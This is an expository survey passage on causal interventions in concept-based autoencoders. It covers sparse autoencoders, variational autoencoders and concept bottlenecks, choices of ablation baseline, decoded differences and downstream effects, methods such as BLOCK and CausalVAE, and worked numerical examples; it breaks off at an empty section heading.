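# Causal Interventions on Learned Concepts in Concept-Based Autoencoders

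## Concept-based autoencoders and the idea of intervening on them

An autoencoder is a neural network in which an encoder turns the input into a code and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code alone. In a concept-based autoencoder, each part of the code should stand for something a person could name, such as the colour of a bird's wing or the subject of a sentence. Researchers build these networks to find out what information an image contains, or what information another neural network holds at some point in its computation. To check what a part of the code stands for, they can switch it off, run the decoder again and see what changes.

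A concept-based autoencoder works much like a police sketch. A witness remembers a face and fills in a form with entries for features such as hair, beard and glasses. The artist never sees the face and draws from the form. If somebody crosses out "glasses", leaves every other entry alone and asks for a second drawing, the difference between the two drawings is what that entry contributed. Perhaps only the glasses disappear. The face might also look younger, because most of the people with glasses this artist has drawn were old. In that case, the "glasses" entry also affected how old the face looked.

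In symbols, the encoder $E$ maps an input $x$ to a concept code $c = (c_1, \dots, c_m)$, and the decoder $D$ maps the code back. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt input is, on average, as close as possible to the original:

$$\min_{E,\,D}\ \operatorname*{mean}_{x}\ \lVert x - D(E(x)) \rVert^2$$

The reconstruction error is whatever the decoder fails to reproduce. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020) point out in *Autoencoders* that a network with enough capacity can minimise this error by simply copying its input, so designers add a restriction. They may allow fewer numbers in the code than in the input, or allow many numbers but penalise the use of more than a few at once. Any code from which the decoder can recover the input satisfies the reconstruction objective, whether or not people can interpret it, so the hope that the parts of the code will be concepts rests on the added restriction.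 The restriction also influences what those parts represent. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) warns that they tend to mirror the geometry the designers assumed instead of the structure of the data.

### Autoencoding data and autoencoding another network

The input $x$ is typically an image. The decoder then also produces an image, which anyone can look at.

An autoencoder's input can also be the activations of another neural network, which are the intermediate numbers it computes. A neural network computes in steps called layers, each of which takes in a list of numbers and passes on a new one. A language model splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer computes a result from this list and adds it to the list. After the last layer, the model converts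 the list into a score for every possible next token. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (Furuichi and Tan, 2026) uses LFM3-1.7B, a small language model with 24 layers and a residual stream of 2,048 numbers per token. The paper's autoencoder encodes those 2,048 numbers at layer 14, rebuilds them and passes the rebuilt version to the remaining layers.

A network's activations are hard to interpret and intervene on directly, partly because networks appear to store more concepts than they have neurons by letting the concepts overlap (superposition). A single neuron then responds to several unrelated things, and Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that this makes it a poor object for a causal test. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018) gave two further reasons in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*,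 where they placed autoencoders at several depths of an image classifier. First, people want to ask whether the network would still have detected a pedestrian without the head, and no single neuron corresponds to a head. Second, activations vary together in complicated ways, so changing a few of them by hand can put the network in a state that no image would produce, which makes its output misleading. Harradon and colleagues reasonably expected the encoder to capture these correlations and so make changes to the code safer, but they argued for this without measuring it.

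The drawback of autoencoding activations is that the decoder outputs another long list of numbers that nobody can read. To interpret it, researchers have to pass it through the rest of the network and observe the output, or train another decoder that turns activations into pictures.

### Four families

Kingma and Welling (2019), in *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders*, trace variational autoencoders to two 2014 papers, one of them their own. For each input, the encoder gives every entry of the code a mean and a spread instead of one fixed value, and the decoder reconstructs the input from a code drawn at random from that distribution. A penalty keeps the distribution of codes close to a simple one chosen in advance, usually a normal distribution with independent entries. Multiplying this penalty by a factor larger than one pushes the entries to be less correlated, and researchers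 hope that uncorrelated entries will represent separate concepts.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually works on activations. Its code has many more entries than the input, and a penalty on their total size keeps most of them at zero for any one input. The three SAEs that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, used offer between 16,000 and 65,000 concepts for a single layer. (Papers on SAEs call them features or latents.) The encoder is one matrix multiplication followed by a function that sets unwanted values to zero. The decoder is simpler still:

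$$D(c) = b_0 + c_1 d_1 + c_2 d_2 + \dots + c_m d_m$$

Each concept $k$ has one fixed direction $d_k$ in activation space. The decoder adds this direction in proportion to $c_k$, and $b_0$ is a constant.

Unlike both of these families, supervised methods start from a list of concepts. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) systematically studied one such method in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. In a concept bottleneck model, one network predicts concepts that people have chosen and labelled, and a second network computes the final answer from those predictions alone. For knee X-rays, the model predicted ten clinical concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and used them to grade arthritis. This model does not reconstruct its input, so it is not an autoencoder. *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks* (2025) adds a decoder, along with an unlabelled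 part of the code for whatever the named concepts leave out. Supervised and unsupervised methods can also be combined, and *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by attaching a supervised bottleneck to an SAE. Supervision gives concepts names but limits which concepts are covered. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) observe in *Concept frustration* that a bottleneck performs worse when the task depends on a concept missing from the list.

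The newest family uses a code that people can read or look at directly. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses a written description of the activation as the code, and Furuichi and Tan's system uses a 32-by-32-pixel picture.

### Why the usual labels show only correlation

The concepts in an SAE have numbers but no names. To name one, researchers usually run many inputs through the encoder, select those that activate the concept most, and ask a person or a language model what those inputs have in common. They use the answer as the concept's label.

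*From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two concepts from a vision model that respond to nearly the same images, and to nearly the same regions within them. One concerns whether a pattern is present and the other how dense it is, but looking at the images that activate them most strongly is not enough to distinguish them.

If two properties always occur together in the training data, no unsupervised reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The autoencoder may then learn one concept for both, and a better labeller would not fix this.

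A concept's label can describe the input correctly and still give a false explanation of the output. *Causal Concept Explanations for Deep Neural Models* (Rountree, Verma and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a bird classifier whose concept "has red plumage" is active on every picture of a cardinal, although its prediction depends on "has crest". Anyone who looked only at the active concepts would wrongly attribute the prediction to plumage. For this reason, some researchers use different terms for different levels of evidence. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a physics study, calls a concept a candidate if it is only associated with a property, validated if it also passes tests of selectivity against matched controls, and causal if it then passes an intervention test on the model's later output.

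### The intervention

The notation for such a test comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A structural causal model is a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes. Writing $do(v = b)$ means replacing the equation for $v$ with the constant $b$ and leaving all the other equations unchanged. This differs from selecting cases where $v$ happens to equal $b$, because those cases usually differ from the rest in other ways too.

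An autoencoder suits this treatment because every equation in it is known. The intervention $do(c_k = b)$ takes four steps:

1. Encode $x$ to get the code $c$.
2. Replace $c_k$ with $b$ and keep every other entry at the value the encoder gave it. Call the result $c^{k \leftarrow b}$.
3. Decode both codes.
4. Compare the results.

The step is a deactivation if $b$ is a baseline value meant to represent the concept's absence, and an edit if $b$ is some other chosen value. The baseline is often zero, but the choice of baseline can change the result.

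One readout of the experiment is the decoded difference:

$$\Delta_k(x) = D(c) - D(c^{k \leftarrow b})$$

If $D$ produces images, $\Delta_k$ is a picture of what the concept contributed to this image. *Sparse Concept Anchoring for Interpretable and Controllable Neural Representations* (2025) describes a very small example, an autoencoder for single colours. Its code has four numbers, and red is tied to one known direction. Suppressing that direction spoiled the reconstruction of red and left the other colours largely intact.

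For an SAE, all terms of the sum except one cancel, leaving $\Delta_k(x) = (c_k - b)\,d_k$. The decoded difference therefore points along the same line for every input, and only its size and sign vary. An experimenter can read $d_k$ directly off the decoder without running anything. This is not possible in an autoencoder with a nonlinear decoder, where the contribution of one concept can depend on the values of all the others, and switching off the same concept may change different things in different images.

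The other readout is the downstream effect, which is available when $x$ is a network's activation. The experimenter replaces that activation with the changed reconstruction $D(c^{k \leftarrow b})$, runs the later layers and records how the output changes. Some of that change comes from reconstruction error and would appear even if the concept were left alone. To account for this, the experimenter can compare the result with the output from the unchanged reconstruction $D(c)$. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (Liu and Deng, 2026) instead keeps the original activation and subtracts only the deactivated concept's contribution, $c_k d_k$.

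Both readouts describe the model, not the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. A bottleneck model can use swelling to predict the arthritis grade, so changing its predicted value for swelling will change the predicted grade. But inducing swelling in a patient would not give them arthritis.

### Three questions about one concept

Asking what a concept means combines three questions. The first is what activates the concept, and strongly activating inputs provide evidence about this. The second is what the decoder produces when the concept is active, which the decoded difference shows. The third is what a later network does with the decoder's output, which the downstream effect shows. In the police sketch example, these questions correspond to what makes the witness tick "glasses", what the artist then draws, and whom the officer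 holding the drawing decides to stop.

The answers often disagree. In an SAE, the encoder weights that detect a concept and the direction that the decoder writes are separate sets of numbers, and nothing forces them to match. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAEs on toy models with known features, notes that a decoder direction can match a feature's direction exactly even though the encoder never activates it when the feature is present. In the language model Llama-3.1-8B, Liu and Deng checked whether each concept's encoder weights matched a coherent group of input tokens and whether its decoder direction favoured a coherent group of output tokens. In the first layers, a large share of concepts passed the input test and almost none passed the output test. In the last layer, more than half passed the output test, but input matches had been negligible since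 the first third of the network.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) measured the gap between what activates a concept and what the concept does to the output. For each of 6,800 concepts from two sizes of the Gemma-2 language model, they listed the 20 tokens that the decoder direction promotes most. An input score measures how many of the concept's most strongly activating tokens appear on that list. An output score measures how much amplifying the concept raises the probability of the listed tokens after a neutral opening. Few concepts scored high on both. One concept that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Another, whose decoder direction promotes "hair", scored zero on input and 0.81 on output, and amplifying it moderately produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

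Despite its near-zero score, the "primary" concept can change the output a good deal, but through words that are not on its list. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model repeated "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary".

Sometimes a concept's meaning becomes clear only when we know both what activates it and how it affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a concept that is active on sentences about business competition and pushes the model towards words about war. A label based on only one of these facts would be misleading, but together they suggest trade wars and bidding wars. Across several language models, labels made from strongly activating inputs were generally better at predicting what triggers a concept, while labels made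 from its effects on output tokens were better at predicting the text the model writes when someone amplifies it.

An SAE writes the same direction for a concept every time, but the effect can vary because the later layers are nonlinear and process a different text each time. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) therefore measures the downstream effects separately in each context and compares them. The effects may form one reusable pattern for some concepts but vary too much to describe briefly for others.

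## Ways to deactivate or edit a concept before decoding

The result of an intervention also depends on what the experimenter puts in the concept's place and what they compare the output with. The right comparison is with the unchanged reconstruction $D(c)$, not with the original input $x$, because autoencoders do not reconstruct their inputs perfectly. The gap between the original and the changed output has two parts:

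$$x - D(c^{k \leftarrow b}) = \big(x - D(c)\big) + \big(D(c) - D(c^{k \leftarrow b})\big)$$

The first bracket is the reconstruction error, which is present even if we leave the concept unchanged. For example, if a decoder always blurs hair and we compared its output with the original photograph, every deactivation would seem to remove sharp hair.

For network activations, the error can be much larger than one concept's contribution. In *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, Li (2026) trained SAEs on vision encoders, which turn an image into a list of numbers for each patch. In one encoder, SigLIP, about 223 concepts were active on each patch, and the SAE left 9.6% of the variance unexplained. If the active concepts shared the explained variance evenly, each would account for about 0.4%, so the error would be more than twenty times as large as a typical concept's contribution.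 In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet that explained at least 65% of the variance, so the unexplained share could be as high as 35%.

### What to put in the concept's place

The table lists the main operations, where $\bar c_k$ is the concept's average value, $x'$ is another input, $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are numbers the experimenter chooses, and $u$ is a unit vector in activation space.

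| Operation | Change | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | $c_k \leftarrow 0$ | What does the output lose when the decoder gets nothing for this concept? |
| Average | $c_k \leftarrow \bar c_k$ | What does this input's value add beyond the usual one? |
| Value from another input | $c_k \leftarrow c_k(x')$ | What would change if $x$ had as much of this concept as $x'$? |
| Rescaling | $c_k \leftarrow \lambda c_k$ | How does the output vary as a concept that is already present gets weaker or stronger? |
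| Fixed value | $c_k \leftarrow \alpha$ | What does the concept produce, even where it was absent? |
| Projection | $x \leftarrow x - (u \cdot x)\,u$ | Does anything along this direction matter, whichever concept put it there? |
| Redirection | the concept's contribution $\leftarrow$ that of an empty input | What would the output be if the input had not mentioned the concept? |

The simplest way to deactivate a concept is to set its value to zero, but zero means "absent" only in some autoencoders. It has that meaning in an SAE, where the encoder gives most concepts a value of exactly zero on any one input. In a variational autoencoder, the training penalty usually centres each entry on zero, so zero is a typical value. If an entry runs from −3 for young faces to 3 for old ones, setting it to zero gives a middle-aged face rather than one without an age.

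Much of the debate about baselines comes from research on switching off neurons or larger components of a language model. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral for these, and *Circuit Breaking* (2023) adds that zero can be such an unusual value for a component that it acts as a strong signal itself. This objection is weaker for an SAE, whose concepts are usually at zero anyway. But if two concepts always occur together, zeroing one still gives the later layers a combination they never received in training.

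*Circuit Breaking* argues that the average is a better replacement for missing information because it is the best general guess when the real value is unknown. However, *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that substituting the average deletes only the information that varies across the inputs used to compute it. In a dataset containing only faces, for example, the average of a "face" concept is close to its value on every image. Substituting it would change almost nothing, and an experimenter could wrongly conclude that the decoder does not use the concept. Averages are also awkward for sparse concepts because they can be values the concept never takes. A concept with a value of 10 on 1% of inputs and zero on the rest, for example, has an average of 0.1.

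Replacing a concept's value with its value from another input ensures that the new value is one the concept actually takes. Experimenters often repeat this with many other inputs and average the resulting outputs. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) distinguishes this from using the average value once. For example, suppose the output is the square of the concept's value, and the replacement values are 0 and 2. Using their average, 1, gives an output of 1, while using each value separately gives outputs of 0 and 4, which average 2. The two methods agree only when the output depends linearly on the value.

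*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) considers another constant, the one that harms the model's performance least. If performance still drops with this constant, replacing the varying value with any constant would cause some harm.

Rescaling leaves a concept at zero wherever it was already zero, whereas forcing a fixed value switches it on everywhere. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, forced a concept to the same value at every token to push a language model towards writing about a chosen topic. They tried 20 values between 100 and 575 and chose the best one for each concept. Li preferred plain deactivation because it has no strength to tune. A supervised autoencoder that scores "smiling" against "not smiling" also lets users swap the two scores.

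Projection works on the activation instead of the code, and it has the same difficulty with zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) warns that setting the component along a direction to zero can greatly worsen a model's predictions even when the model would do almost as well with a more typical constant there. The direction then looks important when it is not. The paper's remedy is to put in the average component, where $\bar x$ is the average activation:

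$$x' = x + \big(u \cdot (\bar x - x)\big)\,u$$

### Redirecting a concept to an empty input

In *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models*, Kumar, Joly and colleagues (2026) represent a concept's absence with the network's response to an empty input, rather than with a number they choose.

BLOCK removes concepts from text-to-image models. In these models, a text encoder turns the prompt into numbers, and a small layer passes them to the part that makes the image. BLOCK replaces this layer with a transcoder, which resembles an SAE but is not strictly an autoencoder because its decoder reproduces the layer's output instead of its input. Exactly 32 of the transcoder's code units are active for each token.

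To remove "Van Gogh", Kumar and colleagues find the units that are active on each token of the name and pair them with the 32 units that are active on an empty token. If unit $i$ has the value $c_i$ on the target token, and its partner $j$ has the value $c_j^{\varnothing}$ on the empty token, the new decoder direction for unit $i$ is

$$d_i^{\text{new}} = \frac{c_j^{\varnothing}}{c_i}\, d_j$$

The actual formula adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. When the target token appears in a prompt, the encoder again gives unit $i$ the value $c_i$, which cancels the $c_i$ in the denominator, and the decoder outputs $c_j^{\varnothing} d_j$. The sum over all 32 pairs is the output for an empty token. The choice of pairing should not matter, and pairing units at random changed the results by less than 0.1 percentage points.

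BLOCK changes the decoder permanently, so it affects every prompt that activates the same units. It redirects all the units active on the target, including any shared with other concepts. Kumar and colleagues therefore measured both how often the target disappeared and how often other concepts remained. After they removed an object from the image generator Flux, an automatic classifier failed to find it in 93.2% of images generated from prompts for it, and still recognised 96.6% of other objects. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, BLOCK removed objects less often than a method that edits the model's weights directly (68.0% against 84.5%), but it preserved more of the other objects (93.0% against 82.2%).

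The results for artistic styles are harder to interpret because the classifier recognised the requested style in only 31.8% of Flux's unedited images. The unedited model would therefore score about 68% for removal, so BLOCK's score of 88.6% is an improvement of only about 20 percentage points. Removal was also incomplete. On Stable Diffusion 3.5, prompts designed to bring back a removed concept still succeeded 25.2% of the time, down from 58.1% before the edit.

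### What zeroing removes from a linear decoder

Because an SAE's decoder is a sum, zeroing concept $k$ removes exactly $c_k d_k$, whatever the other concepts are doing. This does not mean that zeroing one concept leaves the directions of the others untouched. Take two concepts with directions $d_1 = (1, 0)$ and $d_2 = (0.6, 0.8)$, values $c = (2, 1)$ and a decoder constant $b_0$ of zero. The reconstruction is

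$$2\,(1, 0) + 1\,(0.6, 0.8) = (2.6,\ 0.8)$$

Zeroing concept 2 subtracts $(0.6, 0.8)$ and leaves $(2, 0)$. The component along $d_1$ falls from 2.6 to 2.0, even though $c_1$ is still 2, because the two directions overlap and part of what concept 2 adds lies along $d_1$. In general, with directions of length one, zeroing concept $k$ lowers the component along $d_j$ by $c_k\,(d_k \cdot d_j)$. SAEs have many more concepts than dimensions, so their directions cannot all be at right angles.

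Projecting out $d_2$ gives a different result from zeroing concept 2. The component of $(2.6, 0.8)$ along $d_2$ is $2.6 \times 0.6 + 0.8 \times 0.8 = 2.2$, so projection removes $2.2\,d_2$. Concept 2 contributed only $1\,d_2$, and the other 1.2 came from concept 1. The projection leaves $(1.28, -0.96)$, which this SAE cannot produce because its concept values cannot be negative and neither direction has a negative second entry.

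### When the decoder is nonlinear

A nonlinear decoder has no fixed direction to subtract for a concept, because the concept's effect on the output can depend on other concepts. For example, a decoder might output the brightness of one pixel as $D(c) = c_1 c_2$, where $c_1$ is how much of a lamp is in view and $c_2$ is how brightly it shines. Zeroing $c_2$ lowers the brightness by 2 when $c = (2, 1)$, but changes nothing when no lamp is in view ($c_1 = 0$).

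For any smooth decoder, we can get the decoded difference by adding up the small changes as the concept moves from $b$ to its original value:

$$\Delta_k(x) = \int_b^{c_k} \frac{\partial D}{\partial c_k}(c_1, \dots, t, \dots, c_m)\, dt$$

Here $t$ takes the place of $c_k$. In a linear decoder, the derivative is $d_k$ everywhere, so the integral is $(c_k - b)\,d_k$. In a nonlinear decoder, the derivative can depend on every other entry of the code, so the effects of deactivating concepts separately may not sum to the effect of deactivating them together. In the lamp example, zeroing either concept removes all of the brightness, so the two separate effects sum to twice the original brightness. Tests of specificity have to allow for such interactions.

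An SAE only postpones the problem, because the layers after it are nonlinear. For example, many language models rescale each token's list of numbers to a standard size before a layer uses it. Liu and Deng point out that this normalisation acts on the whole combination of concepts, so treating each concept separately is only an approximation. In the two-concept example, rescaling to length one turns $(2.6, 0.8)$ into about $(0.96, 0.29)$. After we zero concept 2, it turns $(2, 0)$ into $(1, 0)$. Zeroing concept 2 therefore lowers the component along $d_1$ before normalisation but raises it afterwards.

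### Two routes back into the network

If the autoencoder works on activations, the experimenter can either pass on the changed reconstruction $D(c^{k \leftarrow b})$ or keep the original activation and alter only the concept's contribution. On the second route, the later layers receive

$$x' = x + D(c^{k \leftarrow b}) - D(c)$$

For an SAE and a baseline of zero, this is $x - c_k d_k$, the form Li uses. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) subtracts the summed contributions of a set of concepts and compares the result with that for random sets of the same size. Jørgensen and Hansen compute the reconstruction error, edit the code, decode it and add the error back, which is the same calculation in a different order.

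Keeping the original activation lets the experimenter compare the result with the network's normal run. However, the reconstruction error may contain part of the same concept, which the edit leaves in place, so a small effect might mean only that the autoencoder captured the concept badly. Passing on the reconstruction instead removes the whole error, including any part of the concept in it, but the network may then behave unusually even with no concept edited. With an SAE, both methods subtract the same $c_k d_k$, but their downstream effects can differ because they subtract it from different activations and the later layers are nonlinear.

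In *Contrastive Concept Importance*, Visser, Roberts and Hammer (2026) compared deletion by two such routes in an image classifier. They wanted to know why the classifier prefers one class to another, such as beagle to English foxhound, so they explained the margin, which is the beagle score minus the foxhound score. They used non-negative matrix factorisation to approximate the classifier's activations near the output as sums of ten concept directions learned from beagle images, with no negative numbers in the directions or the concept values. This method has no encoder network, so it finds the code for a new image by solving for the values that fit best, but its decoder is linear, like an SAE's.

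Visser and colleagues gave each concept a signed share of the margin, measured from a baseline where every concept is zero. One beagle concept counted strongly in favour of foxhound, which its overall importance for recognising beagles had not revealed. They then deleted concepts in order of these scores, using two methods. One edited the concept values and passed on the reconstruction, and the other projected the concept directions out of the original activation.

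Both routes gave the same ranking of concepts and the same direction of effects. Visser and colleagues were more cautious about the size of the scores, because the reconstruction loses information. The sizes would probably differ between the routes even with a perfect reconstruction, because projection also removes what other concepts contribute along the same direction, as in the two-concept example. When no numbers are negative, these overlaps can only increase the amount removed.

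Visser and colleagues compared the two routes on beagles and foxhounds. Their larger test, on 202 pairs of classes, used only projection, so it doesn't show how well the routes agree on other classes. In that test, deleting the two top-ranked concepts moved the margin in the expected direction more than deleting two random ones did.

### Detecting a concept and writing it

All of these interventions need a way to measure how much of a concept is present and a way to change that amount. When concepts overlap, a single direction usually cannot do both.

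In the two-concept example, the component of the activation $(2.6, 0.8)$ along $d_2$ is 2.2, although the value of concept 2 is 1. To measure concept 2 correctly, we need a direction $w_2$ whose dot product is 1 with $d_2$ and 0 with $d_1$. These conditions give $w_2 = (0, 1.25)$, whose dot product with the activation is $1.25 \times 0.8 = 1$. This direction differs from $d_2$ because its dot product must not depend on concept 1, a condition that $d_2$ doesn't have to meet to describe what concept 2 adds to the activation.

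Now suppose we try to remove concept 2 by subtracting along $w_2$ until its measurement is zero. This leaves $(2.6, 0)$, which still includes the 0.6 that concept 2 added along the first axis. The matching detector for concept 1, $w_1 = (1, -0.75)$, therefore gives 2.6 instead of 2, so concept 1 seems to have grown.

Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, learn a detecting direction $w$ and a writing direction $s$ for each concept in an image classifier. (They call the writing direction "encoding" and the detecting direction "decoding". In an SAE, the encoder detects and the decoder writes, so the names are the other way round.) To estimate $s$, they take patches of images that contain the concept and look at how the activation changes as the detector's value rises. They scale the two directions so that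 $w \cdot s = 1$. To give the concept a new value $t$, they then use

$$x' = x + (t - w \cdot x)\,s$$

The edit is a shift along the writing direction, with its size determined by the detecting direction. The target $t$ can be the value from another input, the average over patches with or without the concept, or an extreme of the concept's range.

They tried this on a photograph that a scene classifier labelled "driveway" with 69% confidence. Removing the road from its activations lowered the confidence to 30.5%, and adding a building in its place changed the label to "apartment building", with 22% confidence. In another edit, they replaced the building in the photograph with an aeroplane, which changed the label to "runway". These edits were strong because the target values came from the most extreme 0.005% of the range.

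A smaller experiment tested whether the choice of direction matters. Doumanoglou and colleagues trained a network to recognise bishops, knights and rooks, with the word "rook" stamped as a watermark on half of the rook images in the training set. The network scored 93% on clean test images. When every test image had the watermark, it classified every piece as a rook and scored 34%. They then subtracted the watermark along its writing direction wherever its detector found it, enough to lower the detector's value to its average on patches without the watermark. Accuracy rose to 65% on the stamped images and fell by one point on the clean ones.

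Subtracting along the detecting direction gave no improvement. Nine out of ten random directions gave none either, and the tenth gave a gain of 15 points. This is good evidence that the writing direction was the better choice here, but the dataset had only 210 images. Doumanoglou and colleagues also subtracted the same amount along every direction, so a different amount along the detecting direction might have helped.

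Even when we subtract along the writing direction in an SAE, the detecting direction determines where the subtraction happens and how large it is. Li showed this by copying SAEs and shuffling the encoder weights among the concepts while leaving every decoder direction in place. Li then deactivated concepts with identical decoder directions in the original and the copy, and counted a pair as matching if their downstream effects differed by at most half the size of the original effect. None of these pairs matched. Li also paired concepts by decoder direction across SAEs trained from different random starting points. Between 12% and 70% of those pairs matched, depending on the network, layer and SAE size.

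Directions found in language models without an autoencoder can also be good at detecting a concept but poor at making the model write about it, or the reverse. *The Signs Were Always There* (2026) ranked the individual dimensions of several models by how well they detect a concept and by how strongly they promote it in the output. The correlation between the rankings was only 0.01 to 0.11. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) found that vectors which detect a mathematical concept do not make a model write about it. Vectors that do make a model write a concept's name scored only 0.59 at predicting, 64 tokens ahead, that the model would mention the concept, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

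## Reading a concept from the change in a decoded image

When the decoder produces images, the usual way to examine a concept is a latent traversal. The experimenter encodes one image, varies one entry of the code over a range of values while holding the others fixed, decodes the code at each step and places the resulting images side by side. Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) noted in *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* that researchers without labels relied on traversals because they had no label-free numerical test of whether concepts were separate.

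Most methods for reading a concept from such images come from work on variational autoencoders between 2019 and 2022. Since then, researchers have compared these methods across many models and begun to edit sparse concepts inside image generators.

### Traversals and difference images

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders*, moved each entry from −3 to +3, which covers almost all of a standard normal distribution. One of their datasets was 3DShapes, which contains computer-drawn pictures of a coloured object in a room. They compared a standard variational autoencoder with a β-VAE, which multiplies a training penalty (here by 4). Each row of pictures from the β-VAE typically varied in one way, such as wall colour or object size, while several things changed within a row from the standard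 model.

A traversal can reveal more than a single deactivation. For example, changing an entry from −3 to 0 might have no effect on the image, while raising it above 0 gradually adds a beard. An experimenter who compared only −1 and −2 would miss this change.

Subtracting one picture from the other, pixel by pixel, makes a small change easier to see. The resulting difference image is the decoded difference $\Delta_k(x)$. It is positive where the concept made the picture brighter and negative where it made the picture darker, so a pair of dark glasses shows up as a negative outline. Movement is harder to read. If the concept shifts a ball to the left, the difference image has a mark at both the old and new positions, as if one object had vanished and another had appeared. Scaling can also mislead, because software that stretches every difference image to the full range of brightness makes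 a barely visible change look as strong as the removal of a hat.

A difference image shows how changing one entry affected the decoder's output for one picture, with the other entries held at particular values. The same change may have a different effect on another picture or with other values. Tran, Akimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Unsupervised Causal Binary Concepts Discovery with VAE for Black-box Model Explanation*, tested an earlier method on handwritten letters and found that lowering one entry turned one D into a B and another D into a C. A viewer who saw only the first D would probably have concluded that the entry controlled the middle stroke.

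The viewer also has to name the concept. If a traversal makes a face older and its hair greyer, the viewer can't tell from the pictures alone whether the entry represents age, grey hair or both.

Some of the change in a decoded image may not be part of the concept. In *Exploring the Latent Space of Autoencoders with Interventional Assays*, Leeb, Bauer and colleagues (2021) decoded points along a straight line between two codes from 3DShapes, and the resulting images had blurry, unrealistic shadows. A curved path that stayed closer to the codes of real images gave better results. The blur came from decoding unfamiliar codes, but in a traversal it could easily be mistaken for part of the concept.

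An empty difference image is weak evidence too, because with a nonlinear decoder the same entry may have an effect in other pictures.

### When one concept causes another

Changing one entry while holding the others fixed can produce impossible images if the concepts cause one another. Suppose a lamp shines on a swinging pendulum, which casts a shadow. If we move the pendulum but keep the shadow's entries fixed, we expect the decoded image to show the shadow in the wrong place.

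Yang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *CausalVAE*, built a variational autoencoder in which the shadow follows the pendulum. Its code has four concepts: the pendulum's angle, the light's position, the shadow's position and the shadow's length. Between the encoder and the decoder sits a layer that learns how strongly each concept affects the others. In its linear form, the layer computes

$$c_i = \sum_j A_{ji}\, c_j + \varepsilon_i$$

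where $A_{ji}$ is the strength of the effect of concept $j$ on concept $i$, and $\varepsilon_i$ is the part of concept $i$ that its causes do not explain. The encoder estimates the $\varepsilon$ values, and the layer turns them into concept values. A training penalty keeps loops out of $A$, so no concept can be its own cause. A second step then recomputes each concept from its causes with a mildly nonlinear function, and the decoder draws the picture from the result.

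To intervene on a concept, the experimenter fixes its value both before and after this second step. The step passes the new value on to the concept's effects but does not change its causes. For example, suppose the pendulum's angle affects the shadow's position with a strength of 0.5 in the linear form. Changing the angle from 2 to 0 lowers the shadow's position by 1 and does not move the light. Changing the shadow's position moves neither the pendulum nor the light.

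The two kinds of intervention answer different questions:

| | Pendulum's angle | Light's position | Shadow's position | What the difference image contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 2 | 1 | 3 | |
| All other concepts fixed | 0 | 1 | 3 | What the decoder draws from the angle alone |
| Effects recomputed | 0 | 1 | 2 | That change plus the change in the shadow |

The second row shows what one entry of the code contributes to the picture. The third shows what would have happened if the pendulum had hung at a different angle, provided the learned effects are right.

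Yang and colleagues tested this on about 7,000 simulated pictures by setting one concept at a time to 0. Zero stood for a particular angle, so this changed the concept's value rather than deactivating it. The pendulum then hung at nearly the same angle in every picture, and the position and length of the shadow changed as the geometry requires. In a model they trained with the same labels but no causal layer, changing the shadow's entries sometimes did not change the picture at all.

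A second simulation showed a ball in a cup of water with a hole in its side. A bigger ball raises the water, but changing the water's height should not change the ball. It did in the model without a causal layer, but not in CausalVAE. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, changing "smile" in CausalVAE also changed whether the mouth was open, but changing "mouth open" did not change the smile.

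Yang and colleagues judged these interventions by eye. They also scored how strongly each code entry was associated with its label. On the pendulum pictures, CausalVAE scored 95.1 and the model without a causal layer scored 93.8, a gap smaller than the reported error. The interventions showed a difference between the two models that the association scores mostly did not show.

CausalVAE needs a label for every concept in every training image, and it uses the labels to learn both the concepts and the effects between them. The simulator determines the real effects for the pendulum, but Yang and colleagues had to assume them for faces. The decoded faces therefore show that the decoder follows the learned effects, but not that smiling causes an open mouth in people.

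Later researchers studied when data can reveal hidden causes without such labels. *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025) defines an intervention on a single hidden concept and calls it perfect if it removes all influence from that concept's causes. Here, the interventions are changes in the process that generates the data, and researchers may not know which concept changed or how many concepts there are.

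### Encoding the picture again

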